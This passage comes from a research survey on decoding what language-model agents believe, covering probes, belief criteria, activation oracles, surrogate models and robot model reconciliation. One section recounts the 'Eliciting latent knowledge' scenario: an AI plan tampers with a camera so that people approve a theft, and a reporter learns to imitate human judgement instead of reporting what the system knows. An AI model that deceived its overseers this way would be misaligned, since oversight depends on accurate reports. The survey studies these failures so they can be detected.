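The best-known probes read the state of a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network's input was only the names of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, and its task was to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The error rate was 0.02% when the researchers withheld from training every game that began with one of the four possible openings, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

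To find out whether it was keeping track of the board, the researchers ran games through the network and saved its activations after each move. A simple program worked out the true board, which gave them a label for every square: black, white or empty. They trained probes on 80% of these examples and tested them on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ and converts the resulting scores into probabilities:

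$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with an additional layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

A flexible probe might reach a 1.7% error rate by working out the board itself from some trace of the moves. The researchers therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and that probe's error rate stayed at about 26%. The difference comes from something that Othello-GPT learned.

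The network might still represent the board without using that representation. To check, the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. By this standard, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

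The linear probes had failed because of their labels, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered. Instead of labelling discs as black or white, they labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from 75% to 99.6%. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction in the activations stands for black throughout the game. With the new labels, the intervention became a single addition:

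$$x' = x + \alpha\, w_d$$

Here $w_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. This push worked about as well as the original method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

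### Four criteria for a belief

A probe can find information that doesn't work like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether a representation counts as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs. The black-and-white linear probe fails because it gets a quarter of the squares wrong. The probe was at fault, since the network did track the board.

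Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy, but they treat true beliefs only as a starting point. Accuracy is useful for reconciliation even though $M^R$ has to include the agent's mistakes, because a probe that works where the answers are known is more credible when it indicates that the agent has got something wrong.

Decoded beliefs are coherent if they are logically consistent and don't change when a sentence is rephrased. If "Paris is the capital of France" is decoded as true, "Paris is not the capital of France" should be decoded as false. Azaria and Mitchell published probes in 2023 that were over 80% accurate on a set of sentences about common facts, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect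 something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across different subjects. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements from false ones could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence against uniformity. The criterion is mainly practical, because a probe that works only on the kinds of statements in its training set can't reveal beliefs about anything new.

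Finally, the model has to use the representation when it produces its output. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity, the model should switch to something like the newspaper. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation fails this criterion.

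A model may rely only partly on a belief it represents. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut for nearly full boards. Altering its internal board still changed its predictions in these games, so it seems to have used both the board and the shortcut. The server agent could likewise stop a database partly because it represents the logs as open and partly out of habit.

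Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside language models partly because the models' behaviour provided so little evidence of their beliefs. They wrote in 2024 that language models did no long-term planning and had no robust way of affecting the world. An agent that runs commands for hours provides much more behavioural evidence of what it takes to be true, so there is less reason to rely on activations alone.

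### The gap between decoded beliefs and actions

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes to test whether an agent acts on the information in its activations. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9×9 grid. Before each move, it received a text picture of the whole grid and a statement of whether it had the key, but no record of its earlier moves. The study covers 200 attempts, with 3,194 decisions in total.

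The researchers trained separate probes for the agent's location, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They took one set of readings from the last three tokens of the prompt, before the model had reasoned, and another from the last three tokens of its reasoning. For the first set, they also made the model choose a move immediately, so that each reading had a matching action. They combined the probes' outputs into a probability for every possible state of the game, and these probabilities make up the decoded belief $q$.

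Judging a move also requires knowing what the agent wants. The researchers inferred this from the agent's own moves, using a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. It assigns a value $g(s)$ to each state $s$ so that the moves the agent made lead, as far as possible, to states with high values. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$, the belief-action gap is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

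The first term is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, and the second is the expected value of the move the agent made. In an example that Okcu and colleagues constructed, going up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. A gap of zero would mean that the agent made the best move given the decoded belief, even if that belief was wrong.

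They separate this from the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent could expect to do if it knew the true state before moving.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Has the key, decoded correctly | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Door is open, decoded correctly | 100.0% | 88.6% |
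| Exact location, decoded correctly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Location, decoded to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The first two rows cover all the decisions, and the others cover states the probes had not seen in training. After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, even though the beliefs had become vaguer. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improved consistency did not come from the agent having a sharper idea of where it was.

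The fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is hard to interpret because the gap is measured in units of inferred value, and the researchers inferred the values separately before and after reasoning. The inferred values also explained the agent's choices poorly. They predicted 29.2% of moves from unseen states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for picking one of the four moves at random. Some of the fall may therefore reflect a better account of what the agent wanted.

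The loss of decoding accuracy is also ambiguous, because information can disappear from the tokens that the researchers examined without the agent losing it. The last few reasoning tokens come just before the move, so their activations may hold mostly the decision. The picture of the grid is still in the context, where the model can access it.

It isn't clear that the probes decoded beliefs. gpt-oss-20b had the whole grid in its prompt, whereas Othello-GPT had to infer the board from the moves. A probe that detects the key with perfect accuracy may only be recovering the prompt's sentence about the key. Finding the agent's exact location takes more work, and the probes were much worse at that.

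Asking the model sometimes worked better than decoding its activations. In 15 states, the model always answered correctly when asked whether each neighbouring square was a wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction. In three other cases, the model walked into a wall although it could correctly report that the way was blocked. But the reports came from separate runs, so the model may have detected the wall only when asked.

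The study also leaves out the part of the agent's model that matters most for reconciliation, its beliefs about what actions do. The probes decode the agent's beliefs about the current state, but the formula takes the effects of actions, $T(s,a)$, from the real game. An agent that knew where it was but misunderstood how doors work would therefore appear to be acting against its beliefs.

### Transplanted reasoning and edited activations

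Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the agent's moves. In one experiment, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. They made 396 pairs, cutting the borrowed reasoning about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through, and forced the model to choose. Depending on the cut, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move originally chosen for the prompt. Adding a single sentence that said another move was correct also often changed the model's choice, though less often when it already strongly favoured one move.

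Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited those at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Pushing these activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing the activations at all 12 tokens with those from another decision made the model switch to that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

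This agrees with the file-lock experiments of Mouseli and Moayedi, in which agents followed reasoning written for a different history. But the two kinds of intervention in the grid study differed greatly in size. The median reasoning text was 1,480 tokens long, so a transplant could replace hundreds of tokens, while an activation edit covered at most 12 and left the text in place. The edits also targeted the choice of move, so the study doesn't show what changing the decoded belief about the key or the door would do. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information.

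Another result suggests that facts may explain less of a plan than reconciliation assumes. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and recorded its top-ranked move and its reports about the grid. The top-ranked move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of six reports about the current state becoming correct or incorrect. The model may have been comparing routes, losing track of something it had just worked out, or switching moves for no good reason. Correcting a user's beliefs about the grid would do little to explain a change with any of these causes.

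### The vocabulary problem

A classical planner's model can be read in full, but a probe tests only for the property its training labels describe. A probe for "the logs are open" can't detect a belief about backups. Someone would have to think of backups, collect examples and train another probe. Probes are therefore suitable for checking a suspected difference between $M^R$ and $M^R_h$, but a poor way of discovering one.

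The labels also reflect how the researchers divide up the world. In Othello, the obvious labels are black and white, and Li and colleagues, using these, reported that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. It did have one, but in terms of "mine" and "yours". A board game has few alternative labels to try, but an agent may divide up a server in ways that no administrator would think of. A failed probe therefore doesn't show whether the agent lacks the belief or the researcher chose the wrong labels.

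An accurate probe can also mislead researchers about which categories the agent uses. The more flexible probes read black and white with over 98% accuracy from a network that used different categories, presumably by combining ownership with whose turn it was. This is harmless if the probe translates correctly, since the user needs an explanation in familiar terms. But the translation may fail in new cases, and a researcher who doesn't know the agent's categories can't easily predict which ones.

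### Labels that come from people

A program can label every square in Othello, but for many questions about an agent's beliefs, the labels have to come from human judgement, which creates another difficulty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show under each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predictions look good. One plan might let a thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The system has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly, but the people judging the prediction see only a diamond.

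The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases simple enough for them to understand. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the system represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only where the person would be fooled, and those cases can't be in the training set because nobody could label them correctly. If people mislabel any cases, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

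Christiano and colleagues argue only that the training could go wrong, not that it always would. Still, the problem has proved difficult to fix. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The centre objects that a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers and give varied answers that all seem plausible to a person.

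The same thing could happen to an ordinary probe. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of settled facts, "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners". Suppose administrators read the server agent's transcripts and label each one by whether the database has to stop. A probe trained on these labels may detect what an administrator would conclude from the transcript. The user would then be comparing their own model with a very similar one, and would find few differences precisely when the agent had noticed something people miss.

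The announcement *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which is close to reconciliation without a written $M^R$. The server case is easier than the vault in one respect, because many of the labels don't need human judgement. A program can check whether a process has a file open, for example, though a person still has to judge whether an interruption to the service is acceptable.

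### Turning activations into text

Newer methods replace the narrow probe with a language model that answers questions about activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one called LatentQA, whose creators collect activations from a model, pair them with questions and reference answers, and train a second model to give those answers. In an example from *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), the question is about a model's conversational style and the answer is that it talks like a pirate.

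*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the training to a wider range of tasks. The oracle's prompt contains activations in place of some tokens, followed by a question. The oracle learns to classify the activations, answer questions about the instructions the original model received, and predict the words that came before or after.

These methods ease the vocabulary problem by letting the user ask about backups without training a new probe, but they don't remove it. According to the survey, one difficulty for LatentQA is generalising beyond its training data, and activation oracles reduce this difficulty by using more varied data. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so they may be unable to describe information that is present in the activations. The agent may therefore have considered backups even if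 the oracle doesn't mention them.

Labels from other sources mostly have a version of the same problem as human labels. In LatentQA, a language model writes the questions and answers, so the reader learns to reproduce another model's answers. Training a reader to predict nearby words is better in this respect because the labels come from the text, but it rewards recovering the input, which was also a weakness of the grid-world probes. A reader that is itself a language model may also fill in answers from general knowledge. If it can detect from the activations that someone is maintaining a database, it can produce a sensible reason for stopping the database, whether or not the agent had that reason.

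### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, avoid training a reader. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change to an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at token $t$ affects the final-layer activations at that token and later ones, and average the result over a thousand varied prompts:

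$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Because of the averaging, the scores pick out words that the activation makes the model likely to output in general, rather than words it is about to output in one particular text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently computing $3^2-2$, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" at successive layers, though neither word appeared in the output.

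The researchers also tested whether these representations influence the model's answers. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to swap the item for another by editing the activations. They split each concept's representation into the part that the lens picks up and the rest. Swapping the first part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance.

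The lens makes progress on both problems, because nobody has to choose a question in advance and there are no human labels for a reader to imitate. It also turned up words such as "fake" and "manipulation" when the model's output didn't mention them, so it can reveal more than the output does.

But a list of words doesn't show what the agent believes. If "database", "open" and "stop" all score highly, the agent may think that the database must stop or that it needn't. Mentioning a concept in the prompt can make it appear in the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. The basic method is also limited to single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of reading longer concepts from the same activation.

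A word's absence from the readout is even harder to interpret. In one experiment, the model read a passage that called for an adjective next. When the task was to predict the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared only when the task was to name the part of speech, so a property can guide the output without showing up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed the representations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. If agents work the same way, the lens might pick up a precondition that the server agent had deduced from command output but miss a habit of stopping services. The user needs to know which of the two produced the plan.

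### A probe for the server agent

A researcher who wants to probe for the belief "the database must be stopped" could start with a simpler one, that the old logs are open. The training examples could come from several hundred virtual servers, with the logs open on some and closed on others. The researcher would record the activations just before the agent writes its plan and have a program label each example. The test examples should come from servers not used in training, including some with different database software and some where the command output uses negative phrasing.

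High accuracy on these servers still wouldn't distinguish the agent's belief from the words in its context, the true state of the server, or the conclusion of an administrator reading the same output. That requires cases in which they come apart:

| Command output | Suggested by keywords | True state | Administrator's conclusion | Belief of an agent that reads carefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the logs as open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
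| Lists them as open, then shows the database closing them | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Lists them as closed, but the database has reopened them since | Closed | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Shows they are open only through matching ID numbers in two long tables | Closed | Open | Closed | Open |

A probe that tracks the agent's belief should match the last column in every row. The third row is especially useful because the probe should reproduce the agent's mistake. In the fourth row, nobody can be sure that the agent noticed the matching numbers, so the researcher would also need to see how copies of the agent act when the choice depends on having noticed them.

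To test whether the agent uses the representation that the probe found, the researcher pushes the activations from "open" toward "closed". In an invented example, the agent stops the database in 19 of 20 copies without the edit, 4 of 20 with it, and 18 of 20 after a random push of the same size. The decision then depends on that representation. If the agent still stops the database in 17 of the 20 edited copies, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may be following a habit or may have read the command output again and restored the original belief. Li and colleagues had to edit several layers of Othello-GPT in succession because later layers partly undid the change. An agent with the evidence still in its context has many more chances to undo an edit.

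All of this would establish only what the agent believes about the current state, and the precondition also depends on what the agent expects deletion to do. A researcher could train a second probe to read the expected result of a command, using labels from running the command on the virtual servers. If the agent considered deleting the logs just before it settled on its plan, the activations from that moment might contain the expectation. Otherwise, the researcher has to put the command into the context of a copy of the agent. That introduces an idea the planning agent may not have had, and so gives up the main advantage of reading activations over asking the agent.

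Building the probe is a lot of work for one line of $M^R$. It could be worthwhile for a company whose agents maintain thousands of similar databases, since the same probe could check every plan as the agent makes it. A user with one server and one puzzling plan would learn more, and much sooner, by running copies of the agent with the logs open and closed.

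## Symbolic models learned from the agent or kept outside it

A program could write a planning model of an agent from a long enough record of what copies of the agent do in many situations. The model would use terms the user already knows, such as *database stopped* and *logs closed*. A symbolic model made by observing or sampling an agent is called a surrogate model. An engineer can also write the planning model first and connect the language model to it. The user can read the model in both cases, but it explains the agent's plan only if it has the right connection to the agent's choices.

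### The case for the user's symbols

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that an agent should explain itself to users in their own symbols, whatever it uses internally. They take no position on whether AI systems need symbols to reason well. Without symbols, a user would have to learn the system's internal representations or make do with raw data, such as a video of its behaviour or an image with important regions highlighted. Raw data can be enough for a simple physical skill, but they think it puts an intolerable load on people when a task has many steps and explicit rules. For example, a video of a robot turning away from a door doesn't show whether the door was locked.

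The user must also already understand the symbols, since there is little reason to expect a network's own abstractions to match human ones. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want the agent to build a symbolic version of the relevant part of its model whenever the user needs one. They suggest that people may have evolved such a "symbolic persona" to communicate, and that AI systems could eventually have one too.

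Someone still has to collect the vocabulary and ground each term by connecting it to the agent's data. The system also has to detect when the vocabulary is missing a necessary term. In that case, the agent and the user have to reconcile their vocabularies before they can reconcile their models, and a very capable agent may have to teach the user a new concept.

Writing in the user's language is not enough for a language-model agent to meet the demand. Kambhampati and colleagues have in mind an agent whose decisions all come from an internal model, which the symbols then approximate. When the server agent writes that the database holds the logs open, nothing guarantees that these words approximate whatever produced its plan.

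### Finding a precondition by elimination

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to produce such explanations when the agent has a working model of its task that the user can't read, such as a neural network or a game simulator. The method only needs to sample from this model. Given a state $s$ and an action $a$, the model must return the next state $T(s,a)$ and the cost, or the symbol $\bot$ if the action fails.

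The user proposes an alternative to the agent's plan. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The agent runs the alternative in its own model, finds the step that fails, and then has to explain the failure in the user's terms.

The user supplies a list of concepts, such as "skull on the left", with examples of states in which each is true or false. The system then trains a classifier to detect each concept. The classifiers can take as input either the simulator's state or a network's activations. Those that use activations are called probes.

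The candidate explanations are all the concepts that are false in the state where the action failed. The system samples other states near the agent's plan and the user's alternative, and tries the same action in each. If the action succeeds in a state where a concept is false, that concept can't be a precondition. With $H$ for the set of candidates and $K(s)$ for the concepts that are true in state $s$, each success changes the set to

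$$H \leftarrow H \cap K(s)$$

Suppose, for the moment, that the server agent did have a simulator of the server. The user's alternative is to delete the logs while the database runs, and in the simulator this fails because it frees no space. The user has supplied three concepts, all of them false in that state. The system then samples five more states:

| Sample | Database stopped | Recent backup | Nobody logged in | Deletion frees the space | Candidates left |
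|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | *Database stopped*, *nobody logged in* |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | *Database stopped*, *nobody logged in* |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | *Database stopped* |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | Yes | None |

Sample 3 doesn't eliminate any conditions, because a failure doesn't show which one was missing. After sample 4, the explanation would be that deletion requires the database to be stopped. But in sample 5 the database had switched to a new log file while running, so deletion worked anyway.

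The empty list shows that none of the user's concepts explains the failure, so the system asks the user for more concepts. If the user adds *logs closed*, which was false in the original state and true in all four successful samples, it is not eliminated and becomes the explanation. The missing concept can also be a combination of existing ones, such as "database stopped or log file switched", which Sreedharan and colleagues would add as a single new concept.

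The result depends on which states the system samples. It uses short random walks to sample states close to the two plans, because it only aims for a model that is accurate there. If none of the walks switches the log file, the system tells the user that the database must be stopped. That explanation fits every sampled state but leaves out the better plan. Sreedharan and colleagues note that an agent could adopt the user's alternative if it is at least as good, but the user has to think of it first.

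Because classifiers make mistakes, the full method keeps a probability for each candidate instead of eliminating it outright. Let $P$ be the probability that a concept is a precondition, and let $f$ be the fraction of all states in which the concept is true. If the classifier is reliable, observing the concept in a state where the action succeeds changes the probability to

$$P' = \frac{P}{P + f\,(1-P)}$$

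Starting from 0.5, one success raises the probability to 0.83 for a concept that is true in 20% of states. For a concept that is true in 99% of states, the probability stays at about 0.50, since the concept would probably have been true anyway.

When an alternative works but costs too much, the method looks for concepts that put a lower limit on the cost of an action. In a modified version of the game, if the user suggested attacking the skull, the explanation would be that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

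### Results in two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on four failing alternatives in Montezuma's Revenge. They wrote ten concepts for each of the two screens and added each concept's negation. The search found the right precondition every time within 500 samples. The probability assigned to that precondition was just above 0.5 for the three alternatives on one screen and 0.86 for the fourth. The low values occurred because preconditions such as "no skull on the left" hold almost everywhere, but by then the search had ruled out all the other candidates.

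The other game was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to target positions. In one version, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing. In two others, pushing cost 10 instead of 1 if the switch was off or the player stood on a pink cell. Here the concepts came from 13 graduate students who had played the game. The search again found the right precondition or cost each time, with an average confidence above 0.99.

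The list of concepts always included the relevant one. The researchers had made sure of this for Montezuma's Revenge, and in Sokoban the relevant features were a coloured switch and coloured cells, which players would easily notice. The results therefore don't show how often users would leave out the relevant concept if it were harder to notice and nobody had made sure it was listed.

In the first of two user studies, participants chose between the method's concept-based explanation and a more direct statement of which action had failed or what each action cost. For failed actions, 19 of 20 preferred the explanation that named the missing precondition. For costs, the paper says in one place that 16 of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation and in another that 14 did. With 14, the preference would not be statistically significant at the 5% level the researchers used. Participants rated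 the completeness of the explanations they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have worked.

The second study tested whether explanations helped people play the version of Sokoban that required the switch. Whenever players in one group tried an impossible push, they read which precondition was missing. Players in the other group instead saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the regions an AI player attends to.

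| Explanation | Participants | Average time to finish | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The map highlighted the switch but didn't show that it had to be on, so the symbolic explanation could outperform it fairly easily. The comparison still supports the argument for symbols, since both explanations drew people's attention to the switch but only the group given symbols learned what it was for.

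### What there is to sample from a language-model agent

The elimination works because the system can call the agent's own model to find out what happens when someone deletes the logs in a given state. A language-model agent has no model that can be called this way. A researcher could run the deletion on virtual copies of the server, but the resulting model would describe the server and omit the agent's mistakes about it.

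The researcher could instead have the agent predict the result of deletion in several hundred states and run the elimination on its predictions. These predictions are elicited beliefs, so they may not match the agent's choices. An empty list is also harder to interpret. It means that the vocabulary lacks a concept when the data come from a simulator and good classifiers, but with a language model it could also mean that the predictions don't follow any consistent rule.

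What remains is to sample the agent's choices. Suppose a researcher runs the agent in 200 different states and it never deletes the logs without stopping the database first. *Database stopped* would then survive the elimination, but as a rule about what the agent does:

$$\text{the agent chooses } a \text{ in } s \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ is true in } s$$

A precondition is a claim about what happens if anyone tries the action:

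$$T(s,a) \neq \bot \;\Rightarrow\; c \text{ is true in } s$$

Here $a$ is deleting the logs and $c$ is *database stopped*. The first statement can be true of an agent that believes the second is false. For example, an agent that stops the database only because its instructions require it may expect deletion to work with the database running, or it may have no expectation about that case.

For a classical planner, the inference from behaviour to belief would be much safer. Every action has a positive cost, so an optimal plan includes a step only if the step is needed to reach the goal or reduces the cost of another step. If such a planner always stops the database, its model must make that step necessary or useful. The inference depends on knowing that the agent plans optimally, and nobody knows this about a language-model agent. The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues doesn't help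 here, because it needs carefully designed choices, not a log of routine maintenance.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in an appendix. Their method assumes that the agent reasons correctly over its internal model. If its behaviour doesn't have to follow the model, they write, an explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than it deserves, and someone would need to test whether the agent conforms to the stated precondition. They also suggest using explanations more modestly, to show why one plan is better than another without claiming that this is how the agent chose. An explanation based on virtual copies of the server could do this and help a user decide whether to approve the plan, but it wouldn't reliably predict what the agent will do next.

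### Rules of behaviour from agent logs

Several researchers have built surrogate models from the logs of language-model agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turn logs into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of the steps an agent takes and the steps that can follow each one. Their program reduces every message or command to a type, such as "search" or "edit", and gives each type one state. It then draws an arrow from each type to any type that followed it in the logs, leaving out most transitions that occurred only once.

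Across 12 public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. They fitted new logs almost perfectly and rejected nearly all logs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they capture something about the order of agents' steps. Features based on the machines also helped predict which runs would fail.

On a set of customer-service tasks, a single machine built from the logs of four language models fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these patterns more than the language model does. The perfect fit is limited evidence for this, because the machine was built from all four models' logs and accepts almost any pair of consecutive steps that occurred in them. The models could still differ in how often they take a step and why they take it. But if Cho and colleagues are right, a rule such as "stop, then delete, then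 restart" may describe the company's tools and instructions better than the agent's beliefs.

They also point out that examples of a process's behaviour, such as logs, are not enough to identify the process, a result from 1967. For the server agent, the machine would have an arrow from *stop database* to *delete old logs*. The machine's states record only the type of the last step, so it could not represent whether the logs were open.

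Other surrogate models have similar uses. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, 2026) derives short explanations of an agent's strategy for breaking into 12 deliberately vulnerable machines. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) combines logs with active queries to describe in the user's terms what an agent can do, though it tested only agents with fixed policies or search algorithms. Such models may be enough for a manager who wants to know what an agent typically does or when it is getting into trouble. But reconciliation requires knowing what the agent takes to be true about the alternatives it didn't choose, which rarely appear in its logs.

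### Robots with a model to correct

The alternative is to keep an explicit model outside the language model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does this for a wheelchair with a robotic arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup.

The robot has a database of the kinds of objects it knows, a world model of the objects it currently detects, and an action graph. The graph lists each action as available or blocked, with any unmet preconditions. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model picks out the object and the action in the question and looks for them in these records. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not detect one now, may never have learned the action, or may be missing a precondition. It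 may also already be able to do what the user wants, in which case there is no disagreement.

The user can then correct the robot's world model. If the robot refuses an action because the model lists the microwave as closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the system changes the entry. This reverses the usual direction of reconciliation and allows a mistaken user to put an error into the model.

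The researchers demonstrated the system on the real robot. After corrections, the robot again offered actions that had been blocked, and it completed them. They also tested the system on a digital copy of the robot with 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct in 100% of cases for missing objects and 78.8% for unmet preconditions, and 78.1% of the suggestions for recovering from errors were correct. The same language model did worse on all three when it had only the camera image and general information about the robot. One researcher and the language model itself graded the answers, and their grades agreed closely. The team has not yet tested the system with users.

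Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from poor grounding. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, *ikea_bagganas*, which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of unusual names raised the accuracy from 78.8% to 92.4%.

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a system in which neither side has to start with the correct model. The robot has a planning model and two sets of facts, one for what it knows and one for what it thinks the person knows. A planner uses these to compute what the robot should do and what the person is likely to do. The aim is to find explanations, in both directions, that minimise

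$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

where $\pi^R$ and $\pi^H$ are the policies of the robot and the human, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the policy the human expects of the robot, $\pi^{R(H)}$ is the one the robot expects of the human, and $d$ measures how much two policies differ. Reconciliation is complete when both differences are small enough, even if the two sides still know different things.

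A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot notices them doing something unexpected. A language model then decides whether the person or the robot is missing a fact, and what that fact is. If the robot is missing the fact, the system updates the planning model. If the person is missing it, the robot explains it. In both cases, the robot asks the person to restate what it has said.

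None of this has results yet. Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person and a robot would organise a dinner party. They would compare the person's facts with the robot's by counting how many would have to change to make the two sets the same. They would give both sides only true facts, so the complete truth is the two sets combined. That wouldn't work in the server example if the user wrongly believed that nothing was using the logs, because the combined set would include the false belief.

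In both systems, the language model mainly translates between the user's words and a planning model that engineers wrote. The planning model determines what the robot does or offers to do, so there is a real $M^R$ to correct. These systems show that language models can make reconciliation easier to use, but they don't provide a model for an agent whose language model chooses its actions.

### One shared model for every agent

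*Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) proposes that language-model agents and people work from a single explicit model. It would list an organisation's entities, their relations and current state, the permitted actions, and the rules. Each agent would read its own part of the model and could change the state only through methods declared in the model. There would be no separate models to compare, because each agent's model would be part of the shared one.

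Mantsivoda and Gavrilina's platform, Ontobox, runs systems for a private clinic, car loans and hydroponic farms. They write that these systems confirm the approach is practical, but they give no measurements. They recommend the approach only for settings with clear, stable concepts and explicit rules, such as companies and public institutions, and not for robots in unfamiliar places.

A server only partly fits the description. Its state is easy to inspect, but a scheduled job can change it without using the shared model. Even if every agent had the same perfect record, a language model could misread its part or act on something it learned in training instead.

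### When an outside model is the agent's model

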